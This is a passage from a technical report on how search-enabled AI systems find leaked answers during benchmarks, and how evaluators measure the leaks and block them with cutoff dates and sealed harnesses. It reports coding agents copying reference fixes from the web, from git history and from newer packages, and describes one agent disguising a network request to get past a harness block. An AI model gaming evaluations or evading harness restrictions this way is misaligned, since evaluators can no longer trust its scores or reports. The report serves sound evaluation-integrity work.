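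In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) avoid several of these problems by planting answers. They gave three small open models questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Each model answered with the ordinary documents, with a sentence giving the correct answer added to one of them, and with a wrong answer in that sentence instead. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 53.0% of questions correctly with the ordinary documents, 70.9% with the correct answer planted and 45.0% with the wrong one. The leak therefore raised its score by 17.9 percentage points. The drop with the wrong answer shows that the model was following the planted value, not just benefiting from an extra sentence on the subject.

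They then split the answer between two documents, so that neither was enough alone. The two models they tested still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher with the correct answer planted than with the wrong one. But a detector that looked for a single document containing both the question's words and the answer's no longer worked, and gave the leaked runs lower scores than the runs without leaks. Programming answers are often split this way, with the cause of an error on one page and the replacement code on another, so a leak judge that reads pages one at a time could pass both.

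Planting answers lets an evaluator measure how strongly a system relies on leaks when it finds them. To estimate the effect on a score, the evaluator also needs to know how often the system finds leaks on the open web, which planted answers don't measure.

### Estimating the effect on the score

If *s* is the share of questions with a leaked answer, and *g* is the gain in accuracy on those questions compared with a run without the leak, then

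inflation ≈ *s* × *g*

For Humanity's Last Exam, multiplying 3.4% of questions by 15 points gives a score inflation of about half a point. That is small, but Han and colleagues point out that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were only 2.2 points apart on the exam. The estimate covers only the Hugging Face copies their check could find, so the total effect could be larger.

Measuring how much leaked answers inflate a score requires comparing results on the same questions with and without the leak. Comparing flagged questions with clean ones would also capture their difference in difficulty, and on GPQA would give an estimated inflation of zero or less. Marking every leaked answer wrong, as Anthropic does for Humanity's Last Exam, usually lowers the score by more than the leak raised it.

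The flagged share also needs correcting for the judge's errors. An evaluator can multiply it by the judge's precision and divide by the judge's recall. If a judge flags 10% of questions with 95% precision and 83% recall, the corrected share is about 11.4%.

A high leak rate does not always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search, but it already scored 97% without search, so the leaks could raise its score only slightly.

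In Wang and colleagues' test, the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Even if it would have failed all three without them, the leaks added at most two percentage points to its score. Wang and colleagues say that leaks inflated scores on these questions by up to 4%, which seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions, 24.83%, and its score on the 77 with no flagged address, 20.78%. The rest of that difference could come from the flagged questions being easier, or from chance, since the agent answered only 37 questions correctly in total.

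MedMCQA has far more leaks, so it gives a more reliable estimate of how much they inflated the score. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and 85% of the others. Multiplying that gap by 24.3%, the share of questions with leaked answers, gives an inflation of about 2.5 points. This estimate also compares different questions, so if the leaked ones were harder, as the GPQA result suggests they can be, the true inflation was higher.

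### What this implies for Stack Overflow questions

No one appears to have published a direct measurement of how often search-enabled systems find leaked answers to Stack Overflow questions. The nearest large study, *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), covers 83 software-engineering benchmarks but measures leakage into training data, not what a system could find by searching. It found average leakage rates of 2.8% for Java benchmarks and 0.7% for C and C++ benchmarks.

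By analogy, the medical results give good reason to expect leaks from Stack Overflow copies, but we can't use them to estimate how often those leaks occur. Exam-preparation sites, forums and flashcard collections republish the same questions, much as scrapers republish Stack Overflow threads, so blocking one site leaves the other copies available. Stack Overflow answers may be even easier to find, because a copied thread normally includes the replies. But the system may have to adapt a forum reply to the test problem, whereas it can use a multiple-choice answer as is.

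Restricting the system to a reputable source may not prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which searches a curated collection, retrieved no leaked answers for the 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues then tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark made from abstracts in PubMed, a medical database that Valyu can search. They found leaks for most of these questions (78% according to the paper's main text, 65% according to its appendix). A programming assistant that searches only Stack Overflow would have the same problem with a benchmark made from Stack Overflow.

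Benchmark makers can remove some easily searched questions before release. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the exam's makers looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with search, reviewed them by hand, and dropped any whose answers were easy to find. The Perplexity agents still found copies of the finished exam a few months later, because screening before release can't remove copies made afterwards. For a benchmark built from Stack Overflow, the same screening would reject many questions the makers wanted to keep, since the answers are already online.

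The formula shows how much the effect on the overall score depends on the missing measurement, which is how often a system finds the posted solution. About 600 of the 1,000 DS-1000 problems have a posted solution that should still work. If a system found that solution for half of the 600 and its score on those problems rose by 15 points, its overall score would rise by 4.5 points. If it found the solution for only one in twenty, with the same 15-point gain, its overall score would rise by less than half a point.

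## Checking bug-fixing runs for copied fixes

Researchers have measured how often systems look up the published solution to a bug-fixing task, and some of the rates are far higher than those for exam questions. Bug-fixing runs are also easier to check, because each task has a reference fix that the evaluator can search for in what the system read and what it submitted.

### Three routes to the fix

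The most direct way to copy a fix is to find it on the public web. A system with network access can identify the project from the supplied code, then open the merged pull request or download the repaired file. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026) describes an agent that found a mirror of SWE-bench showing both the hidden tests and the reference fix.

The fix can also be in the files that the test supplies. Git stores a project's history as a series of saved changes, called commits. If whoever prepared the task restored the old files but left the later commits in place, the system can read the fix without a network connection. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines such a task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The task's copy of the project had 692 named entry points into its history, and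 the reference fix was still reachable. Claude Opus 4.7 listed the commits for the file it had to write, found the one with the fix and displayed the whole solution before writing its own version.

Agents can also copy fixes from newer package releases. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes read the developers' fix by installing the latest release of the library it was supposed to repair or by opening the current code on GitHub. An installed package can also reveal that a fix exists without showing it. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 issue in the data-processing program jq, in which the test environment contained a version of jq newer than the bug. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, inferred that someone had already fixed it and started searching for the fix.

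### Later commits in SWE-bench Verified

In 2025, researchers at Meta reported that agents working on SWE-bench Verified could read commits from after the bug. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to an issue on the benchmark's GitHub page, titled "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation". The maintainers already had code meant to hide later commits, but it missed some. They said the fault had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, although they had searched only briefly and had no automatic way to check old run logs. According to Jain, they then removed the later history from the official test environments and did more cleanup in early 2026.

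The repair did not fix copies that evaluators had already downloaded, including Cursor's. Users also found the same fault in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark whose 731 public tasks come from 11 projects and often require changes to several files. Evaluators therefore need to inspect the copy they run, even if the maintainers have announced a repair, and remove any history after the starting point.

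CAISI searched its own logs for copied fixes and published the results in November 2025. Five models had attempted each of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified once, with internet access so that they could install the software each task needed. A language model searched the logs, and people confirmed every successful case it reported. Only o3 had used newer code to solve a task, and it did so in two of the 498. Claude Opus 4 had opened some later commits, but none contained the reference fix for the issue it was working on.

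CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. Its Opus 4 example shows that checking only for the reference fix is too narrow. The model searched the commit history for a number related to the tests and found a later commit that changed tests for the same issue. Those tests can reveal what the repaired program should do, even without the fix.

The maintainers of SWE-bench (2025) published a simpler check that needs no run logs. Their program ignores comments and any files that the reference fix did not change. It checks whether every block of changed lines in the reference fix appears word for word in the submission. On SWE-bench Verified, submissions matched the reference fix on an average of 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 of 500, and no normal submission exceeded 13%. The one outlier, from a system called Honeycomb, matched on 78.7%, but its file contained 2,236 answers instead of 500.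 Only 3.2% of the 500 relevant answers matched, and the extra answers were probably reference fixes included by mistake. The maintainers plan to question any submission that matches on more than 20% of tasks.

A match does not prove copying, because many fixes are so short that an honest programmer would write the same lines. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write code changes that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The model did not see the reference fix, but 28 of its 91 passing changes were identical to it after minor cleanup. Rajan's explanation is that the shortest passing change is often the fix itself, although the model may also have remembered some fixes from training.

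The 20% threshold would also miss a lot of copying. A system that matches on 7% of tasks without copying could copy fixes word for word on another 65 tasks and still not exceed the threshold. If the system renamed one variable in each copied fix, none of those copies would count as matches. The check is useful for catching a submission like Honeycomb's, but not for estimating how often systems copy.

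### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Jain's audit for Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, found far more copying than CAISI had. A language model read the issue and the full log for each of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. It was not told whether the run had passed, so the result could not influence its judgment. In 57% of the runs, Opus had found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced the fix almost verbatim. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the supplied repository's history. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

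Jain then reran the benchmark in a sealed harness, which replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked network access except to a list of sites that distribute software packages. The table compares scores in the open and sealed harnesses and gives the drop on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark with projects in several programming languages.

| System | Pro, open | Pro, sealed | Drop on Pro | Drop on Multilingual |
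|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | Not given | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |

The drop depended on the model's effort setting as well as its version. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings, but 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points at the settings in Jain's table. Jain also saw more attempts to find the fix when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

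Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because its Composer 2.5 competes with Anthropic's models and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Composer had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain says that Cursor does not treat Composer's open score as reliable. A company trying only to make its rival look bad would have left that result out. Jain also reports no comparison between the auditor's labels and human judgments, which is a more serious weakness. The rerun doesn't depend on those labels, so the drops in score are stronger evidence than the 63% figure.

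The sealed harness also gave only an approximate measure of copying. Like any blocked rerun, it removed legitimate material, which may have made the drop too large. But it still allowed access to package sites, and Jain mentions no limit on release dates, so a system could perhaps have read the fix in a newer package. That would have made the drop too small.

### How much the copied fixes raised the score

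Successes with a retrieved fix accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score (63% of 87.1). If Opus had needed the lookup every time, its sealed score would have fallen to about 32%. Instead it fell by 14.1 points, so Opus apparently could solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix:

(54.9 − 14.1) ÷ 54.9 ≈ 74%

The estimate assumes that the auditor labelled the runs correctly and that those 731 runs produced the score of 87.1%. It also makes a less certain assumption, that the whole drop came from tasks where Opus had retrieved the fix. Opus kept more than three quarters of the retrieved successes if the sealed harness also made it fail tasks it had solved without retrieving the fix, and less if it solved some tasks that it had failed in the open harness.

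Even without that last assumption, Opus must have solved about half of the tasks in the sealed harness where it had previously retrieved the fix. Suppose it repeated all its other successes, worth 32.2 points, and also solved every task it had failed before, worth 12.9. Those tasks would supply only 45.1 of its 73.0 points in the sealed harness. The remaining 27.9 points would have to come from 51% of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix.

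Dan and colleagues measured this more directly. They found that an unnamed leading model had copied the reference fix verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). The 114 it no longer solved make up 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's test.

Ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for little of the drop. In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark that blocks code-hosting sites and hides test files. Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes became failures after the leaks were blocked, while only 15 failures became passes. If chance were the main cause, the two numbers should be much closer.

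In the formula for score inflation, Opus 4.8 has an *s* of about 55% and a *g* of about 26 points. Most lookups made no difference to the result, but there were so many that the rest added 14 points to its score. An evaluator who marked every copied success wrong would report a score of about 32%, which greatly understates what Opus could do without looking up fixes.

The sealed scores may still include fixes that the models remembered from training. Dan and colleagues point out that the public projects and their fixes are older than the models they tested.

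### Why the rates vary between tests

A copying rate describes a model in a particular harness. Luo and colleagues, at Scale AI, reviewed 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They counted a pass as a violation only if the log showed a specific shortcut, evidence that the agent knowingly chose it, and a link between the shortcut and the grade. The table gives their results for the original SWE-Bench Pro. A task counts as a violation if at least one of the model's passing attempts on it was a violation.

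| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 104 | 68.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Copying rose up to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which fits Cursor's finding that newer models copied more than older ones, but it fell in the latest models. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better behaviour, because they collected the runs under different conditions and did not give every model the same access to the network or to later commits. A different harness could account for some of the change.

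Part of the fall also occurs because the table includes only tasks that the model passed, so a task is left out of a model's rate if the model stops copying and fails it. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had used a shortcut on 12 of those 13. This effect is small here, since on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 had violations on 66.7% and Fable 5.1 on 11.1%. GPT-6 Astra had no violations and passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6-Sol, so it apparently solved most of the tasks on which the older model had copied, although it is also a stronger model.

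The main route also differed between audits. Most of the violations Luo and colleagues found involved the repository's history, while Opus 4.8 in Cursor's test used the web about six times as often as the history. The audits covered different models and access settings, so neither gives a general ranking of the routes, and a model may have used one route less only because another was easier.

Closing one route to the answer can leave another open. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues removed the protected commit from the history and confirmed that the recorded shortcut no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained in another folder, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they deleted the copy, none of four further attempts reached the protected material, though four attempts are too few to rule out another route.

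Programmers read old commits to learn why code looks the way it does, and a system may do the same, so reading the history is not by itself evidence of copying. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, removed later commits from the supplied projects and then reviewed a coding model's training runs. The model still searched the history in 21.1% of runs. It solved 56.6% of the tasks in those runs, compared with 60.0% overall, so searching the history apparently gave it no advantage once the later commits were gone.

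The Qwen model succeeded in 72.3% of the runs in which it retrieved files containing a solution. Those files probably helped, although the comparison doesn't account for differences in task difficulty. The team had also cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it, but it calls such measures "insufficient on their own" because models found other shortcuts as they improved.

An evaluator should examine what a command returned as well as the command itself. Luo and colleagues first run a fixed search for history commands, outside addresses and grading files. When a history command appears, their program compares the command's output with the code the agent submitted. A language model then reads the run, a second model challenges its verdict, and if the two disagree, a third decides. The same comparison would work for web pages and package files, and it should look for the lines the reference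 fix added.

Two of the paper's authors also labelled 39 runs by hand, and they agreed on 31. The models gave the same verdict as the authors on all 31, but those were the clear cases, so the comparison doesn't show how well the models handle runs on which people disagree.

Searching the log for the addresses of code-hosting sites is a useful first step. Dan and colleagues found requests to such sites in 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 with the network open, and in 25 of those runs the model had downloaded the task's own project. But an evaluator who looked only at the apparent destination would have missed an attempt in another run, where Gemini disguised a request for a Go software package as traffic to the model's own server. The harness refused the request.

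### Where SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro now stand

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good way to compare leading models. The maintainers have repaired the history leak in the official environments, but faulty tasks and training-data contamination remain problems. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve and found that at least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although it still runs 484 of the 500 tasks. Scores are also close to the maximum. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, gives a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5.

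When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's review estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of software engineers identified 249. In one task, the instructions asked for a line with one leading space, but the hidden test required two. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of the quality of the tasks and did not mention copied fixes.

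The two problems are related, because copying the reference fix lets a system pass a test whose requirements it could not have known. In Cursor's open harness, Opus 4.8 failed 12.9% of the tasks. If 34.1% were broken, as the engineers judged, Opus passed broken tasks making up at least 21% of the benchmark. Tests that checked too little could explain some of those passes, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves about 12% of the benchmark where Opus passed despite a fault that usually makes an honest pass harder. Opus may have guessed some of the missing requirements from the surrounding code, but copying would also explain these passes.

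Some of the 14 points Opus lost in the sealed harness may therefore come from tasks that a good programmer would also fail. If so, the drop measures how much copying raised the score but overstates how much Opus relied on copying to solve fair tasks.

Evaluators can use broken tasks to detect leaks. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a Django parameter that the issue did not clearly call for. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. A pass like this suggests that the answer leaked, and the run log can help evaluators tell whether the system looked it up or remembered it.

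Published scores for the original SWE-Bench Pro are hard to compare because developers use different harnesses. *Vibe Coding* gives a developer-reported score of 69.2% for Opus 4.8. This is nearly 18 points below its score in Cursor's open harness and closer to its sealed score. The difference could come from network access, the effort setting or the harness's tools. Without a description of these settings, readers can learn little from a score about whether the system could have copied fixes.

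Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in October 2026. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. For each repaired instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference fix wrote a solution from the new text, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The new harness removes later commits and lets the system contact only the server that runs the model. SWE-Bench Pro Verified instead blocks a list of sites, so the system can still reach unlisted mirrors.

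Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the V2 tasks. V2 can still separate weaker systems, and scores on a set of 51 harder tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but neither set can rank the best models. Rajan also found that wrong solutions can pass the tests for 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks. One such solution was supposed to rewrite any search query, but it was only a table of answers for the 16 queries in the tests. Rajan had asked a model to look for these weaknesses, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary systems exploit them. Blocking the web does not prevent this kind of false pass, because a system can write the table without finding the reference fix.

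## Choosing a cutoff date and applying it

The harness for SWE-Bench Pro V2 blocks all web access so that the system being tested can't look up answers, but this also removes manuals and forum threads it could fairly use. A cutoff date is less restrictive because it excludes only later material. The evaluator has to choose the date, then enforce it in everything the system can read: search results, opened pages, the project's history and the package index.

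### Candidate dates for one item

An evaluator can base the cutoff on any of four dates.

| Cutoff date | What it withholds | What stays in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Day before the question | The thread, all its copies and everything newer | Material older than the question |
| Day before the answer or fix became public | The answer, all its copies and everything newer | Older material, the question and any early discussion of it |
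| Day before the benchmark's release | Copies of the benchmark and papers about it | The original answer and its early mirrors |
| End of the model's training data | Anything newer than the model could have learned | Any answer published by then |

The ideal cutoff falls between the posting of the question and the posting of its answer. On Stack Overflow that gap can be only hours, while most date filters work in whole days. If the question and answer have the same date, a cutoff on that date lets the answer through. A cutoff on the day before the question is safer, and the system loses little because the harness supplies the question anyway.

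Bug reports often stay open for weeks or months, so the cutoff can fall between the report and the fix. The system can then read the error logs and guesses about the cause that users have added since the report, as a developer would have done. The fix becomes public when its author first uploads the code, which may be long before the project merges it, so a cutoff just before the merge can leave the whole solution available to the system. SWE-bench applies a similar cutoff to its optional hints, which include only issue comments posted before the pull request's first commit. Even these comments need checking, since a user may have pasted a working fix into one.

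Han and colleagues set their cutoff one day before each benchmark's release, assuming that nobody needs later knowledge to answer the questions. This works for an exam with newly written questions, because the answers first become public with the exam, though they warn that some question writers may have drawn on material already online. The rule works poorly for Stack Overflow and GitHub items, because their answers were public before anyone built the benchmark.

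The end of each model's training data is a poor search cutoff for comparing models, because each model would search a different collection. That date can also fall before an event the question depends on. In the Chroma example, a cutoff at the end of GPT-4o's training data would block both the accepted answer and every account of the change that caused the error. A cutoff on the day before the question would block the answer and leave those accounts available. The evaluator should still record when the training data end, because a search filter can't remove answers the model has memorised.

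### A timeline with invented dates

Suppose a programmer asks a question on March 12, 2019 and accepts an answer the same day. Researchers include the thread in a benchmark released on June 5, 2023. An evaluator runs the benchmark on March 12, 2026, using a model whose training data end on December 31, 2024. These dates are invented. The table shows what the system could find under three cutoffs if every page carried its true date.

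| Material | Date | Cutoff March 11, 2019 | Cutoff June 4, 2023 | Cutoff December 31, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual for version 2 of the library | May 10, 2018 | Available | Available | Available |
| Original thread with the answer | March 12, 2019 | Withheld | Available | Available |
| Scraper's copy of the thread | May 20, 2019 | Withheld | Available | Available |
| Manual for version 3 | October 4, 2021 | Withheld | Available | Available |
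| Benchmark copy on Hugging Face | August 1, 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | Available |
| Paper that prints the item | February 9, 2025 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

The 2023 cutoff removes the copies of the dataset but leaves the original thread and the scraper's copy. An evaluator who searched the run logs only for the benchmark's name would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that no answers had leaked.

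The 2019 cutoff removes every copy of the answer, but it also removes seven years of other material, including the manual for version 3. If the grader runs version 3, the system has to write code for that version without access to its manual.

The earlier cutoff also catches more mirrors that keep the original posting date. A copy that a scraper site posts in 2025 but dates "March 12, 2019" would pass the 2023 cutoff but not the 2019 one. A copy can pass the 2019 cutoff only if it has a false date or, in some search services, no date.

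### One cutoff for the benchmark or one for each item

A single cutoff is simple to set and gives every item the same collection. It works when all the answers became public at about the same time, as with a new exam. When the questions span several years, no single date works well, because a cutoff that protects every item has to come before the oldest answer. The newest items then lose years of documentation that their askers could have read.

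A single cutoff would remove most of the documentation FreshStack is about, even though the benchmark's questions span a short period. The cutoff would have to fall at the end of 2022 to come before all the questions, but Thakur and colleagues deliberately chose topics that appeared on Stack Overflow from 2023 onward. A separate cutoff for each question would keep almost a year and a half more documentation for a question from June 2024.

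Using a separate cutoff for each item takes more care. The harness has to reset the date for every item, and it must not share stored search results between items. Otherwise, a page saved for a 2024 question could reach the system during a 2023 question. The same applies to notes an agent keeps from one task to the next. Older questions also have less material available, so lower scores on them may partly reflect the smaller collection.

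Setting a separate cutoff for each question or pull request is worth the effort for most benchmarks built from Stack Overflow or GitHub, because the benchmark makers already have the dates.

### Date filters in search services

Search services' date filters do not all use the same date. Google combines several signals to estimate when a page was published or significantly updated, because any one signal can be wrong. These signals include the date shown on the page and date fields in its code, both of which the site's owner writes.

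Google users can add "before:" and a date to a search query. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before* reports that this operator is still in beta after six years, and quotes a warning that a document's exact date can be difficult for Google to determine. Because the model writes its own queries, the harness has to add the operator to each one and remove any conflicting date the model included.

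Programs can instead set a date range through Google's Programmable Search Engine, as Google's *Filtering and sorting search results* explains. However, Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* gives API users until January 1, 2027 to move to another service. The suggested replacement covers up to 50 domains, and anyone who needs to search the whole web has to contact Google. An evaluator planning a new test should therefore choose another service, and anyone who has published results from this one may be unable to repeat them under the same conditions.

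Several companies sell search to developers of AI systems. The table draws on Tavily's documentation, Brave's *Service APIs*, Valyu's *Filter by date* and Exa's *openapi specification*, which is older than the others. The Perplexity entry comes from what the company told Han and colleagues in 2025.

| Service | Date the filter reads | What happens to undated pages |
|---|---|---|
| Google Programmable Search Engine | Google's estimate, or a date field that the user names | Pages without the named field drop out of a strict sort; not stated for date ranges |
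| Perplexity | The page's metadata | They may get through |
| Tavily | Publication date or last update | Not stated |
| Brave | Not stated | Not stated |
| Exa | Publication date, with a separate filter for discovery date | The wording suggests that the publication filter drops them |
| Valyu | Publication date, or the capture date of a stored copy | The strict setting drops results with no stored copy from before the cutoff |

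The *Library Reference* for brave-search-python-client, a client library for Brave's search service, describes the date filter as using the date of discovery. Unlike a publication date, a discovery date cannot be invented by a scraper. If the service found a page before the cutoff, the page existed by then. However, the filter also excludes an old manual if the service discovered it after the cutoff. Exa used to offer discovery-date filters too, but its *search api guide for coding agents* now lists them as deprecated. The guide also describes a content-freshness setting, which controls how recently Exa fetched a page's text. An evaluator could mistake this setting for a date filter, but it has no effect on which publication dates appear.

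Tavily's phrase "publish date or last updated date" doesn't specify which date applies when the two differ. A page published in 2018 and updated in 2022 with the answer to a test question would pass a 2019 cutoff based on its publication date but fail one based on its update date. Tavily's listed result fields include no date, so the evaluator can't tell from the results which date the filter used.

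The services also differ in whether they include the end date. Valyu and Google's programmable search include it, while Tavily describes its filter as returning results from before that date. To allow material up to March 11, 2019, an evaluator would enter March 11 in Valyu and probably March 12 in Tavily. The evaluator can check this by searching for a few pages with known dates.

Valyu warns that even a page correctly dated before the cutoff may contain text added since. It offers searches that use copies captured within the chosen period, but by default it fetches the live page when it has no such copy. An evaluator has to choose the strict setting, `"only"`, to drop the result instead. This mode also accepts an exact time, so a cutoff can fall between a question and an answer posted on the same day.

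Some search services also use a language model to answer the query. The evaluator should turn this feature off, because the answer may come partly from what that model memorised, which a date filter on web pages doesn't restrict.

### A rule for each page, including undated ones

A search filter does not cover pages the system reaches by following a link or typing an address from memory, so the harness has to check the date again before it delivers any page. The pseudocode below does this for a Stack Overflow item. For a bug fix, the first line would use the date the fix became public.

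```
function deliver(page, item):
    cutoff = item.question_date - 1 day

    copy = newest stored copy of page captured on or before cutoff
    if copy exists:
        return copy.text

    dates = every publication or update date found for page
    if dates is empty:
        log(item, page, "withheld: undated")
        return nothing
    if latest(dates) > cutoff:
        log(item, page, "withheld: too late")
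        return nothing

    log(item, page, "live text with an early date")
    return page.live_text
```

The function uses a stored copy when one is available, because the capture date shows that the text existed by then. Otherwise, it uses the latest date it can find, so that an old page with a recent update doesn't pass the filter based only on its publication date.

The filter withholds undated pages. This is the cautious choice for a test built from public answers, since some copies of those answers carry no date. It also removes old manuals that have no date. An evaluator who wants to keep the manuals can allow undated pages from a short list of documentation sites, but should choose the list before seeing any scores.

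The last two lines are the weakest part of the rule. They would let through a scraper's page with a false early date, or a page whose owner changed the text but not the date. A stricter version would return nothing in those lines too. The log entry at least lets the evaluator review these pages after the run and report how many there were.

The same function should handle search results. Snippets come from the search service's current index, so the harness should cut a new snippet from the stored copy or show only pages that pass. Filtering leaves fewer results, so the harness should request more than it needs. Exa returns up to 100 results per search and Tavily up to 20. Using the service's own date filter first still helps, because it keeps recent pages from filling the list.

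### Limits on repositories and package indexes

The dates in a project's Git history are a poor guide to what was public at the time. Each commit records when its author wrote the change and when someone last applied it, and both dates come from the developers' own computers. A developer may also write a commit in March and keep it private until June.

It is safer to cut the history at the starting commit, the version of the code that the system receives. The evaluator keeps this commit and the ones it builds on, and removes everything else. Deleting the names of later branches and releases is not enough, because the commits remain in Git's storage and the system can open them by ID. The evaluator also has to clear Git's record of earlier positions (the reflog) and make Git delete commits that no remaining branch or release uses. Searching the cleaned repository for the reference fix's commit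 ID and the lines the fix added will show whether this worked.

Replacing the whole history with a single commit, as Cursor did, is simpler and less likely to leave something behind, but it removes the old commits that a developer could have read.

When the system reads a repository for documentation, GitHub shows the current version by default, but it can also display the repository as it stood at any past commit. The harness can find the last commit dated before the cutoff and redirect the system to it. This method relies on commit dates, but an error of a few days matters less for documentation than for the repository that contains the fix.

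Package installers have suitable date settings. For Python, uv's `exclude-newer` option ignores files uploaded after a given date and treats a file as unavailable if the index gives no upload time. For JavaScript, npm has a similar option called `before`. A system that can run commands can leave the option out, so the evaluator should enforce the date on a server between the system and the package index. The evaluator should also block direct installs from code hosts, because these bypass the index.

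Some tasks need a tool that is newer than the cutoff, such as a program that runs the tests. The evaluator can install it in advance or exempt it from the cutoff, but should never exempt the project under repair. Software already in the test environment needs the same check, as Jain's jq example showed.

### Fixing the collection first and testing on later questions

The evaluator can also fix a collection of documents at one date and test only on questions asked afterwards. No answer to those questions can be in the collection, so the same collection works for every question. But the system has to be limited to that collection, since the live web contains the later answers.

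Lei, Noei and colleagues (2025), in *Never Come Up Empty*, used this design with Stack Overflow. They took 3.4 million Java and Python posts with accepted answers from a data dump covering 2008 to December 2024. They reserved the posts from May 2023 onward for testing and let the system search the earlier ones. After removing test questions whose titles also appeared in the searchable posts, they had 2,755 about Java and 9,016 about Python. They used all the Java questions and an equal number of randomly chosen Python questions, 5,510 in total.

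For each question, GPT-4o wrote a hypothetical answer, and the system searched for old accepted answers with a similar meaning. It first required a similarity of 0.9 out of 1, then lowered the threshold in steps of 0.1 until it found a match. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote the final answer from the search results. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave these answers an average of 5.76 out of 10, compared with 5.04 for the answers the askers had accepted. The judge also rewarded detail, which favours a model's long reply over a forum user's one line of code.

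The result depended on how close the old answers were. Llama's answers scored higher than the accepted ones for the roughly three quarters of questions where the system found an old answer with a similarity of at least 0.7, and lower for the rest. Some of the later questions were probably old problems asked again, since matching titles would miss reworded duplicates. One example in the paper, how to get a whole number out of a Java database result, is an old problem. Finding an old answer to it is fair, but a test of whether a system can solve new problems should leave such questions out.

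Lei and colleagues did not report scores without search for the later questions, so the experiment does not show how much search helped on them. They made that comparison only on 385 questions that GPT-4o had adapted from threads in the collection, where Llama's average rose from 5.31 without search to 5.95 with it. An evaluator who adopts the design should run the later questions with and without search.

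Even with the collection fixed, a model may have learned the answers in training, so the questions also have to be newer than every model involved. Lei and colleagues state that all their test questions postdate the release of Llama 3.1 8B, but the questions begin in May 2023 and their reference list dates the model to 2024. GPT-4o, which wrote the hypothetical answers, has training data up to October 2023, which could include some of the threads. Starting the test set in 2024 would have removed the overlap with GPT-4o's training data, but some questions would still predate Llama's release.

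The text of the collection also needs a date. A data dump contains each post as it stood when Stack Exchange made the dump, so an answer from 2015 may include an edit from 2024. An old question can have a new answer. The evaluator should date answers separately from questions and use Stack Overflow's edit history to restore the text as it was on the chosen day.

FreshStack also uses a fixed collection, but without a cutoff date. Thakur and colleagues copied the latest version of each GitHub repository, so a question from early 2023 may come with documentation that the developers wrote a year later, perhaps because many users had the same problem. This suits a test of retrieval, but to test what a system could have done at the time, an evaluator would have to rebuild the collection for each question's date, and the LangChain part alone has 203 questions and 10 repositories. It would be more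 efficient to store each version of a file once, with the dates when it was current, and search only the versions current on the cutoff date.

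## Testing whether the date filter works

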